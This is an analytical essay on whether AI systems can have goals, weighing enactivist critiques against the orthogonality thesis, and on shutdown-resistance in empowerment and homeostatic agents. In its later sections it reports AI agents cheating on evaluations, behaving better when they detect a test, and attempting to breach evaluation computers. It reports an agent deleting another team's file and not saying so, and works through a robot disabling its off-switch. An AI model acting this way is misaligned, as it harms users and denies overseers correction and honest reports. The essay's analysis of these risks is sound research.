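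A target-seeking torpedo senses its target, corrects its course and follows when the target turns. Jonas concluded that sensing and moving aren't enough for purposeful action, because the torpedo has no concern for anything. Even if he is right, the torpedo still sinks the ship, and if it locks on to the wrong ship, it is effective at doing something its makers didn't want. So the reply does change the subject from who owns the goal to what the machine brings about, but the misalignment arguments were always about the latter.

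The missile example doesn't establish everything MIRI's argument needs. Engineers chose the missile's kind of target in advance, and it has no plan for dealing with people who want to switch it off. An enactivist can accept the example and still doubt that anything without needs could cope with an open-ended world. Jaeger, like Heylighen, thinks that an organism can tell what is relevant because some things affect its survival, whereas nothing is relevant to an algorithm. This is a claim about competence, so experiments can provide evidence against it. It becomes less plausible if systems without needs keep getting better at unfamiliar, loosely defined tasks.

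A biological virus is a test case for a different assumption, that a goal must belong either to the system itself or to somebody who designed it. A flu virus has no metabolism and relies on a cell's machinery to copy itself. By the enactivist standard it isn't a self-producing system, so it has no norms of its own. But nobody designed it either. Natural selection has shaped it to spread, and new strains evade the immunity people acquired from earlier ones. Doctors can predict a good deal by asking what would help the virus spread, even if strictly speaking it isn't trying to do anything.

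The virus is a better example for MIRI's purpose than MIRI's own comparison with invasive species, which drive out competitors without hating them. An enactivist can easily reject that comparison because an invasive species is alive and has needs. The virus also resembles machine learning in one respect, since training keeps whatever scores well and can produce behaviour that no engineer wrote down or wanted. But a single virus doesn't plan, and its apparent cunning comes from selection among enormous numbers of copies. An enactivist could also say that the virus's directedness derives from the living cells it infects, as a program's goals derive from people. That may be so, but the virus harms the patient wherever its directedness comes from.

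### Why a circle has no direction

MIRI's reply does not challenge the enactivists' first premise. Some philosophers who share much of the enactivists' starting point reject that premise, or at least the usual argument for it. Villalobos and Ward point out that Maturana, who helped invent the concept of autopoiesis, never concluded that living things have purposes.

Enactivists combine two ideas under the word "autonomy". One is that an organism determines its own behaviour, whereas a cash machine follows outside instructions. Villalobos and Ward answer with Maturana's view that every physical system responds according to its own structure. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the music, but the recorder's construction determines how it responds. On this view, a tape recorder determines its own behaviour as much as a cell does.

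The other idea is operational closure. The paper contrasts an arrow, which has a starting point and a direction, with a circle, which has neither. The loop of sensing and movement runs through the environment, which is just one more link in it. We see the organism as directed towards the environment because we observe it from that part of the loop. If organisms really are directed at the world, something other than the closed loop must explain it.

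Enactivists also argue that an organism responds only to certain features of its surroundings, such as sugar, and that this makes those features matter to it. But a candle flame depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon, and nobody concludes that oxygen is valuable to the flame. Villalobos and Ward say that if neither closure nor selective response produces a purpose on its own, enactivists need to explain why the two together would.

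Enactivists can reply that the flame isn't adaptive. It does nothing to find more oxygen when the supply runs low, whereas a bacterium changes direction when food becomes scarce. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but don't examine it, which leaves a gap in their case. But a thermostat also responds when the temperature drifts from its setting, and Froese and Ziemke deny that it has goals of its own. So adaptivity alone isn't enough either, and enactivists still have to explain what the combination adds. They may be able to, since a whole can have properties that its parts lack. Villalobos and Ward allow that other grounds might justify the enactivist view.

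### Swingball and the power grid

The philosopher Kathryn Nave wants to defend the idea that only living things have goals of their own, but thinks the usual definition is too broad. In *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022), she imagines a robot playing swingball, a game in which players hit a ball tied to a pole. The ball keeps circling only because the robot hits it, and the robot swings its arm only when the ball comes past. The two processes depend on each other, which makes the pair operationally closed, and each would stop without the other, which makes the pair precarious. If the robot also adjusts its stroke to the wind, the pair begins to look adaptive as well, but Nave doesn't accept that it is an agent.

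She gives two reasons. First, neither the robot nor the ball does anything to secure the energy they use, which comes through the robot's power cord. Second, only their activity is precarious. If the game stops, the robot, the pole and the string remain, and someone can restart the game the next day.

Nave's remedy is to look for closure among constraints instead of processes. A constraint channels a process without being changed by it while the process lasts. A steam engine's cylinder is a constraint because it makes the expanding steam push a piston instead of letting the energy spread out as heat. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. But enzymes eventually wear out, and the cell has to build new ones using ribosomes, which also wear out and need replacing. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends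 on it. The steam engine fails this test because running it doesn't build new cylinders.

The control centre for Britain's electricity grid keeps the voltage at 400 kilovolts, partly automatically, by adjusting prices and calling on reserves. It runs on electricity, so if it failed for long enough and its backup generators ran out, it would shut itself down, and in that weak sense it depends on its own success. But its chips and copper wires would survive the blackout and it could start again when the power came back, whereas a bacterium that lost its energy supply would fall apart beyond repair. Nave concludes that the bacterium has something it could in principle learn to care about, and that the control centre's goal will only ever be ours, however sophisticated its software becomes.

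Her criterion is much harder for a machine to meet by accident than closure and precariousness alone. It also exposes a weakness in defining goals purely by results. A pendulum returns to its resting position, so it has a goal if a goal is just a state that a system tends to reach. Defenders of the misalignment arguments can accept this, because they care about how many obstacles a system can get round to reach a result, and a pendulum can get round hardly any. But they then have to treat goals as a matter of degree, and they can't claim to have found what makes a bacterium's interest in sugar its own.

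Nave's test doesn't measure how much damage a system can do. Most bacteria pass it and are harmless, and the grid's control centre could black out a country despite failing it. A machine that gathered materials and rebuilt its own worn parts might come much closer to passing. It would then have a stake in its own survival, as the enactivists require, and need a steady supply of energy and materials that people also use.

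## Whether the kind of being fixes the values

A machine that rebuilt its own worn parts would need things that a program on a rented server doesn't, and it might come to want them. Some critics of the misalignment arguments generalise from cases like this. They think a being's values depend on what kind of being it is, whereas according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence can serve almost any goal.

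The thesis can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

- In principle, there could be an extremely intelligent agent that wants only paperclips. Bostrom defends the thesis in this sense.
- The training methods that developers actually use could easily produce a very capable system with goals that nobody wanted.
- Even among beings with bodies and needs, greater intelligence doesn't determine what they want.

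Predictions of catastrophe depend mainly on the claim about training, because an agent that is merely possible can't hurt anyone.

### Whether reason can do without feeling

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the report on the Santa Fe workshop, doubts that anything could be like the paperclip machine. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain, and the body only supplies information and carries out actions. She counters with evidence that the parts of the brain that control thinking have extensive links to those that control sensing and moving. People also seem to understand many abstract ideas through physical ones, as when they talk about grasping an argument.

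Mitchell extends the point to emotion, selfhood and culture. She thinks emotions and social biases help make intelligence possible, even though they look like obstacles to good reasoning. In people, she argues, intelligence is a tightly integrated system that includes desires, a sense of self and a commonsense understanding of the world. She therefore objects to Bostrom's paperclip machine and to Russell's imaginary climate-control system, which would lower carbon dioxide by reducing the human population to zero. Both machines seem to lack basic common sense but keep all the speed and precision of a computer.

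Mitchell's evidence shows how evolution put human reasoning together, but not whether reasoning could be put together in some other way. She says only that it is "not at all clear" that the parts can be separated. That is a fair objection to anyone who treats the thesis as obvious, but it falls well short of showing that a brilliant paperclip maker is impossible.

If no mind can reason well without emotions, a superintelligent machine would have emotions, but they might not be kind. Many ambitious and vindictive people have had minds that fully integrated emotion and reasoning.

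Mitchell's objection is stronger against the claim about training. In 2021 she wrote that nobody knew how to give machines common sense. Language models have since learned a good deal of it from human writing, which is presumably why GPT-4o rejected the plan to cure cancer by giving everybody tumours. The same writing is full of human values, so a model trained on it acquires some grasp of what people care about along with its competence. Experiments can test whether the model keeps both when developers train it further.

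### One argument, two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more logical objection. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
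3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word partway through is invalid, even if its premises are true. Their table shows where they see the tension, and the question marks are in the original.

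| | Orthogonality | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental intelligence** | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| **General intelligence** | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

Müller and Cannon then try each meaning in both premises. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Somebody brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reconsider that goal, so a machine that far exceeds human abilities should be able to as well.

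If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes the problem. Programs such as AlphaGo are already superhuman at reaching a set goal, but they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing program would have to go beyond its frame (the range of things it treats as relevant) and consider things like its power supply or its opponent's bank account. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this would not also consider whether winning matters.

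They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

But the general is a better example for the other side. Every change of frame in the story serves the fixed purpose of winning the war. A general can be brilliant at moving between frames and still be fighting for a terrible cause. Müller and Cannon also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point was to have fun together. That adult puts having fun together above winning, but presumably cared about the child before sitting down to play.

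An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a system can search far beyond its task for ways to complete it without reconsidering the task itself. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking exercise that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying. Still looking for the answer, it wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the computers that ran the evaluation. This set off a security alert but did no damage. One incident is little evidence of what a far more capable system would do with time to reflect, but it does weaken the suggestion that searching widely for means leads naturally to questioning the end.

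### What a Go player could think

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) defends the original argument by replying that both its premises can use the instrumental sense of intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until somebody produces a clear exception.

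Müller and Cannon list four ways a superintelligent machine might fail to reform itself. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, able but not inclined to, unwilling to revise them after reflecting, or willing to revise them but not to act on the result. Häggström rules out the first, since a superintelligent machine can do whatever people can. He also rules out the last, because in AI a system's goal is what it acts towards. He expects such a machine to reflect on its final goal at least sometimes, and leaves open how often. But he doubts that it would revise the goal.

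He calls his reason goal integrity. A paperclip maker that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal needs a standard for "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. If it expects a billion paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from changing it, it keeps the goal. Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires this, but a machine that compared its options this way would keep its goal.

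Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find, unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the stronger AI promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The paperclip maker then changes its goal because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence.

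Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo and ask which thoughts it could have. In the usual misalignment argument, they say, it can realise that robbing a bank would pay for a bribe, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. They find it arbitrary that it can realise all this but apparently can't realise that promises are worth keeping, or that some things matter more than Go.

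Häggström answers that a thought can be accessible to a machine in two senses. The machine may be able to consider whether a statement is true, or it may be able to conclude that it is true. Higher intelligence makes it harder to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go player can consider every thought on the list, but if "negative utility" means fewer wins, killing everyone has no negative utility unless it reduces the number of wins.

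This makes it sound as though the machine had misunderstood a word. He gives a better answer later, when he fixes the meaning of the moral terms. The machine could fully agree that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, or that it reduces the balance of pleasure over pain, and still go ahead because it cares about Go. On a small scale, something similar appears in the records of AI tests, where AISI found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In other cases the model held back, so considering the question sometimes made a difference.

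The weak spot in Häggström's defence is the idea of a final goal. When the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip maker couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström replied that its goal would then never have been simply to make paperclips. That protects the thesis by definition, and he later admits that the reply is somewhat circular. It also leaves open whether real systems have final goals of this kind. Häggström doubts that people do, and sees their willingness to try out one life goal after another as a sign of confusion. A language model trained on human writing may be more like people than like the paperclip maker, in which case its goals could shift, though the argument gives no reason to think they would shift towards ours.

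### If moral truth could move a machine

Müller and Cannon seem to expect reflection to improve goals. Häggström sets out what would have to be true for anyone to rely on that:

- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows it will act on it.

Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each claim a 60 per cent chance and treated them as independent would give the combination about a 22 per cent chance. That would lower a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe to about 8 per cent, even if the true morality were certain to protect people. Häggström's estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is around 10 per cent.

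The true morality might not protect people. Häggström notes that if all that matters is pleasure, a machine that acted on this would have reason to turn as much matter as possible into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which the machine converts almost the whole accessible universe but leaves people the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, though they don't endorse that view.

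They also object to defending the risk argument by saying that no goal is better than any other. A warning about extinction would then, they argue, only express the speaker's own ethics, and nobody could even discuss whether another ethics was better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical about objective morality, yet says he argues about ethics almost every day.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Müller and Cannon say they may have missed something and that the risk is worth investigating. They also expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, which is a large part of what Russell warns about. Their objection is about what is possible in principle for a machine that reflects as people do, and much less about what training produces.

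Häggström also raises an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. As a machine reflects, its goal might change until it reaches one of a handful of stable goals, some good for people and some terrible. This falls between the orthogonality thesis, which implies that the machine could settle on almost any goal, and the Tall Order, which implies that it could settle on only one. In that case, developers would have to start the machine close enough to a good stable goal. An enactivist could add that a being's body and needs help determine which goals are stable, which is close to a possibility Cannon explores in a paper of his own.

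### Two animals and one carcass

Cannon argues in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that the central problem is relevance. For example, a machine that solves climate change by getting rid of people has solved the wrong problem. Cannon thinks most alignment research, including Russell's proposal, responds by trying to state the problem better. Russell wants machines that start out uncertain about people's preferences and learn them from people's behaviour. Such a machine would be cautious and let people switch it off. But its makers would still be defining its objective from outside, and Cannon sees no guarantee that it would come to understand much more.

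He starts instead from autopoiesis and sense-making, the enactive account of how things come to matter to a cell. On this account a being's world consists of whatever makes a difference to it, and its own nature decides what that is. Cannon draws two arguments from this. The first is:

1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
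3. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.

The second takes that conclusion as its starting point:

1. What a being values depends on what kind of being it is.
2. Beings of similar kinds will have shared, and therefore aligned, values.
3. So if AI systems and humans are beings of similar kinds, their values will be aligned.

He concludes that developers should make AI as similar to humans as possible. His first suggestion is to use the four Es as design principles, which would make the machine a precarious, living system with a body.

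The first argument moves too quickly from relevance to value. Two chess players treat the same squares as relevant but want opposite things to happen on them. The second argument has a bigger gap, because beings that value the same kind of thing can still come into conflict. If two hungry hyenas each need 8 kilos of meat and find a carcass with only 10, they fight because they are the same kind of being and value the same kind of thing. A hyena and a zebra wouldn't fight over the carcass, because zebras don't eat meat.

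Two hyenas can each value food for itself. Their values match in kind, but they can't both get what they want. Two parents at a sick child's bedside want the same outcome, and either can bring it about for both. Alignment requires people and machines to want the same outcomes, as the parents do, but being similar kinds of beings guarantees only that their values match in the way the hyenas' do.

Similarity is also a matter of degree, and a small difference can have large effects. A machine with human needs that could copy itself and think a thousand times faster than we do would be like us in most respects, but those two differences might be the ones that mattered in a conflict.

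Cannon concedes much of this. Humans resemble one another far more than they resemble any other creature, yet they have built enough nuclear weapons to threaten their own existence. He says that similarity guarantees neither aligned values nor safety, and that he wants a shared sense of the problem rather than agreement about the solution. That would be useful, because a household machine that felt the cold would be much less likely to let the house freeze by oversight, even if nobody had written warmth into its objective. It might still put its own warmth ahead of the occupants'.

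Cannon also concedes that people want AI partly because it is a tireless machine, and that the more a machine resembles a human, the more of that advantage it loses. He treats this as a reason to think harder about what we want from AI. It is also a reason to doubt that companies would follow his advice, since they can already hire humans.

Cannon's objection applies most directly to beings with bodies. A body plausibly narrows the range of goals, because an animal that cared only about paperclips would soon starve. Within that range, people with much the same needs want very different things, and some fast to death for a cause. Cannon's conclusion also leaves out intelligence. If values depend only on the kind of being, a more intelligent hyena still wants the carcass and is better at getting it, which is close to what the orthogonality thesis claims.

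His first argument offers no reassurance about machines without bodies or needs. If the kind of being fixes the values, a system very unlike us will have values very unlike ours or, according to stricter enactivists, no values.

### What cheating rates can and cannot tell us

Recent tests compare the behaviour of machines of roughly the same kind. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates run from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that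 another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

By enactive standards, these systems are all the same kind of being, because they run on computers, have no metabolism and need nothing. If that kind determined how they behave, we would not expect the highest rate of cheating to be almost eighty times the lowest. An enactivist can reply that cheating doesn't express a value, because these systems have no values. That may be correct, but the cheating still does harm, since the other team loses its file.

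The spread is much weaker evidence for the claim about training, because the models also differ in ability, and a model that can't do a task honestly has more to gain from a shortcut. Gray Swan reports cheating rates of 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so rates vary a lot even within one company. But those models may also differ from Gemini 3.8 Flash in skill and training. At most, a cheating rate shows how readily a system breaks the rules to finish a task, not what its final goal is.

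A low rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for the earlier Fable 5.1. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, some models will cheat more in real use than in tests.

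There is better evidence that training matters independently of ability. AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking exercises, and that the rate of attempts showed no clear trend as models became more capable. It concludes that the details of training, including training meant to align the model, substantially affect this behaviour. AISI's automated monitor probably misses some attempts, so the true rates may be higher.

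An experiment on fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model further training, comes closer to holding ability fixed. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. Successful cheating then rose from 28 to 78 per cent on tasks where it would do serious harm. In a second experiment, they trained only on tasks without oversight, and successful cheating rose from 23 to 50 per cent on tasks where the model had to evade oversight.

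The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, and people who checked the ones that allowed cheating found that 88 per cent worked as intended. The training may have made the model better at cheating as well as more willing to cheat. Even so, the whole change is hard to explain as a gain in general intelligence, because the researchers started from the same model each time. This counts against the hope that competence and decent values will stay together once a model has learned them together from human writing. But these researchers set out to teach cheating, so we can't infer from their results how often ordinary training has the same effect by accident.

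## Self-maintaining agents and the drive for survival and resources

Training can make a model more willing to cheat, but it doesn't give the model anything to lose. Some researchers want to build machines that have something to lose because their bodies can break and they must meet their own needs. They expect such machines to cope better with an unpredictable world and to care more about people. The prediction that almost any capable agent will seek resources might also apply less strongly to these machines, because needs can be met, as when an animal eats until it is full, whereas the goal of making as many paperclips as possible has no limit.

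### Machines with something to lose

Engineers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) ask whose goals these are. They think an intelligent agent in a changing world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, with priority over its other goals. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, which means keeping internal variables such as energy or temperature near a set point. A machine designed this way would monitor its own body and act to keep it within a safe range. HSE University's *What Can Make Robots More Human-like?*, a report of a lecture by Damasio, states that robots need to become vulnerable if they are to become like humans.

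*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, which Damasio wrote with Leonardo Christov-Moore and eight others, turns this idea into definitions that a programmer could use. The first condition of embodiment is embeddedness, which means that events in the environment can change the agent's sensors, its actuators and its policy for choosing actions. A low battery might blur a robot's camera, weaken its motors or add random errors to its decisions. In most simulations, the program can lose the game, but its sensors and actuators always work.

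The second condition is mortality. A terminal state is one that the agent can't leave, and a mortal agent drifts towards such states unless it works to avoid them. Many simulations have end states too, but the program then starts again. Christov-Moore and colleagues define an agent's health as its chance of staying out of terminal states over some period, and its vulnerability as how much changes in its own parts make a terminal state more likely. They also rank events by how much time and energy it would take to reverse them. Putting the lid back on a glass jar takes much less than restoring a smashed jar, and an agent can't reverse its own death.

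### Empowerment in bits

An agent that can't foresee every danger needs to be able to respond to whatever comes. Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore suggest that a mortal agent should maximise its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can determine what it will later sense. In symbols,

Empowerment(*s*) = max(*p*) *I*(*A*₁…*Aₙ*; *Sₙ*)

Here *s* is the present state, *A*₁…*Aₙ* is a sequence of *n* actions, and *Sₙ* is what the agent senses afterwards. *I* is the mutual information between the actions and *Sₙ*, which is the amount of information, in bits, that the actions provide about *Sₙ*. *p* assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions, and the formula uses the *p* that makes *I* largest.

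Suppose a robot can reliably reach any one of four rooms. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Locking two of the rooms reduces its empowerment to 1 bit. If faulty steering also sends the robot to the other open room a tenth of the time, its empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. A dead robot stays in the same state whatever commands its motors receive, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. It resembles the power in Turner's theorems, except that its definition doesn't involve rewards.

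### A subgoal becomes the goal

An agent that maximises empowerment has keeping its options open as its goal, whereas the agent in the classic argument does so to achieve something else, such as delivering coffee.

If there is a 0.2 chance that somebody switches off the robot with four rooms, whatever it does, its empowerment is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits. Disabling the switch raises this to 2 bits, so the robot disables it. It would leave the switch alone if disabling it removed enough of its other options. For example, if the effort drained the battery and put one room out of reach, the remaining three rooms would give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is just under 1.6.

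The best objections to the classic argument don't apply to this robot. Gallow's objection concerns agents with random desires, which this robot doesn't have. Thorstad's relies on the agent having other values, and a pure empowerment maximiser has none. Nor can this robot leave its task to somebody else, as the coffee robot could, because nobody else can keep its options open after it dies.

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that "an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction". They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. The paper offers no test of either suggestion. Even if the first is right, a vulnerable agent could still be dangerous, so the comparison would matter most if developers had to build one kind or the other.

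Their point about irreversible actions is stronger. An agent that has learned how damaging an irreversible mistake can be should avoid drastic gambles, including many of the actions people most fear from powerful AI. But the agent's own death is the least reversible outcome it faces, so the same caution gives it a strong reason to avoid permanent shutdown. It might accept a temporary shutdown, much as an animal accepts sleep, if it expects people to switch it on again, because it would keep most of its long-term options.

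### Enough to eat, but not enough in store

Homeostasis looks safer than empowerment because a homeostatic agent has a set point at which it can stop. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent's drive measures how far its internal state is from the set point, and its reward is the drop in drive from one step to the next. A well-fed agent gains nothing from another meal and may lose reward by overeating. Unlike the paperclip machine, it has a limit on how much it wants to consume at once, but it can still want resources to consume later.

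Suppose an agent needs one unit of energy a day. Its supply delivers exactly one unit a day, but fails on any given day with probability 0.1. If the agent starts with *r* units in reserve, it runs out within *r* + 1 days only if the supply fails every day, which has probability 0.1^(*r*+1). The chance of running out is 10 per cent on the first day with no reserve, 1 per cent over two days with one unit in reserve, and 0.1 per cent over three days with two units.

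How large a reserve the agent wants depends on how far ahead it plans. The table gives the chance that the reserve runs out within ten days and within a hundred days if nothing refills it.

| Reserve | Runs out within 10 days | Runs out within 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | almost certain |
| 2 | 7.0% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 98% |
| 10 | 0 | 42% |
| 18 | 0 | 0.5% |

The agent never consumes more than one unit a day, but to keep its risk below 1 per cent it needs 4 units for ten days and 18 for a hundred. The set point limits how much it consumes, but not how much security it seeks. An agent with no reserve could instead cut its ten-day risk from 65 per cent to about 10 per cent by taking control of the supply and lowering the daily chance of failure to 0.01. If people sometimes switch off the power, they are one of the causes of failure that the agent has reason to reduce.

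Needs with limits still have some advantage, because each extra unit of reserve is worth less than the one before. Over ten days, a fifth unit lowers the risk by only about 0.15 percentage points. If fetching it carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a fatal accident, the agent would do better without it. A paperclip maker, by contrast, values its millionth paperclip as much as its first. So even a small concern for other things could make a homeostatic agent stop accumulating reserves early, provided that it isn't planning for centuries and storage isn't almost effortless. A machine that can keep its reserves in a bank account can store them more easily than an animal that hoards food.

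Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, combines needs with an ordinary task. Interoception is the sensing of one's own internal state, and for a machine this could include its energy, heat or mechanical strain. Each variable has a preferred range, and the agent's reward is

*r* = *r*(task) − λ*c*

where *c* is the cost of straying outside the ranges and λ sets how much this cost matters. Candia-Rivera suggests that success at the task then can't make up for serious internal instability. The subtraction alone doesn't guarantee this. With λ at 2 and a cost of 3, a task worth 10 still leaves the agent with a reward of 4.

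Whether such a machine would resist shutdown depends on which variables its designers choose. If the designers include stored energy and treat an empty battery as a disaster, the machine has a reason to guard its supply. If they include only heat and strain, shutdown fully meets the requirements on both, and the machine loses only its reward for the task. Candia-Rivera also wants machines to adjust their subgoals when their internal state strays, instead of relying only on outside rewards. That would make them more robust, but a machine might then set aside its owner's task to correct its internal state.

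### Hungry agents take bigger risks

An agent can protect itself without a set point or any reward for surviving. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, studied agents that try only to have as varied a future as possible. At each step, such an agent scores

α*H*(*A* | *s*) + β*H*(*S′* | *s*, *a*)

The first *H* measures how varied the agent's actions are in state *s*, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state *S′* is after action *a*. The weights α and β set how much each term counts, and later steps count for less. An agent that picks evenly among nine moves gets about 3.2 bits a step from the first term. A dead agent can only stay dead, so it scores 0 forever. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) says this reverses the usual picture by treating rewards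 as a means of staying alive.

In one simulation, the agent moved through four rooms with a little food in each. It used a unit of energy at every step and could store up to 100. It stored enough to explore all four rooms, whereas an agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source. When its energy ran low, the first agent stopped exploring and went directly to food. Mylonas (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found a similar switch from exploring to seeking food in agents that can't observe everything and must act on their beliefs about the world.

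Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also simulated a mouse that had to get past a cat to reach its food. When the mouse had plenty of energy, it ran from the cat, but when it had little left, it risked capture to eat. An animal about to starve has little to lose. Similar behaviour would be a problem for anyone who plans to control a self-maintaining machine by cutting off its power, because the machine might go from cautious to reckless as its battery ran down.

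These simulations don't test whether an agent would build up reserves for security, because the agent could hold at most 100 units and had nowhere to store more. They also didn't include anyone who might want to switch the agent off.

### From vulnerability to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect mortal agents to care about others as well as themselves. Their argument runs:

1. A mortal agent needs to keep its options open over a long time.
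2. Other agents can open up its options or close them off.
3. When agents depend on one another, cooperation usually leaves each of them with more options than conflict does.
4. An agent that is part of its world has no fixed boundary, and may come to treat whatever reliably coordinates with it as part of itself.
5. So it will tend to protect other agents' options along with its own.

The third step depends on what the others have to offer. A machine that needed people to repair it would have a reason to keep them healthy, but only until it could repair itself. It might still restrict their freedom, as a farmer who needs healthy cows keeps them behind a fence. The fourth step extends care to partners who are reliable and whose plans fit the agent's own future, which is unlikely to include a person who intends to switch the machine off.

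*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests which conditions lead agents with needs to help each other. Its first simulation is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait for some. At every step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. An agent that goes without food has a 0.1 chance at each step of dropping from high energy to low, and the episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

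Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the Possessor 20 times each. The first had only its own needs. The second could also see the Partner's energy. The third couldn't see it, but the Partner's need counted towards the Possessor's own drive at half weight. The fourth had this coupling and could also see the Partner's energy. Only the two coupled versions learned to share. The third passed food constantly, while the fourth passed it mostly when the Partner needed it.

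This follows from the numbers in the simulation. Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. Feeding the Partner relieves a drive of about 2.9, and half of this, about 1.5, counts for a coupled Possessor. Skipping a meal gives the Possessor a 0.1 chance of acquiring the same drive, which is an expected increase in its drive of about 0.3. Without the coupling, the Possessor would face the same expected increase and get no relief in return.

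In a harder version, the Possessor had to carry food across a grid and work out the Partner's energy from its expression. The Possessor learned to read its own expressions and then read the Partner's the same way. The pair survived for about 350 steps when the Possessor only observed the Partner, about 2,100 when it was only coupled to the Partner, and 2,600 to 2,800 when it did both. Reading the Partner this way worked partly because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same link between energy and expression, an advantage that a machine trying to read people wouldn't have.

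Vulnerability alone didn't produce care, even between two agents of the same kind, so the designers had to write the Partner's needs into the Possessor's drive. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the result as support for extending the self to include others. The result is evidence that this coupling works, but not that agents would develop it by themselves.

The experiment isn't quite a fair test of their argument, though. The reward is the drop in drive, so a well-fed Possessor that keeps eating earns 0 at every step, however long the episode lasts. It therefore loses no reward when the Partner's death ends the episode. An agent that maximised its long-term options would have had a selfish reason to keep the Partner alive.

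The agents of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues do value a long and varied future, and one of them gave up some of its own freedom for a pet's. The pet moved at random in the same space, and the agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that restricted only the pet. When the agent valued only the variety of its own actions (β = 0), it left the fence open about half the time. When it gave equal weight to the unpredictability of its surroundings (β = 1), it left the fence open nearly all the time, although this meant using the lever less.

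When an agent opened a fence to let a pet roam, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues called this a basic form of altruism, which seems too strong. The agent opened the fence because a roaming pet made the world less predictable. It would have done the same for a leaf blowing in the wind, and would have had no reason to free a pet that wanted to get out and then lie still.

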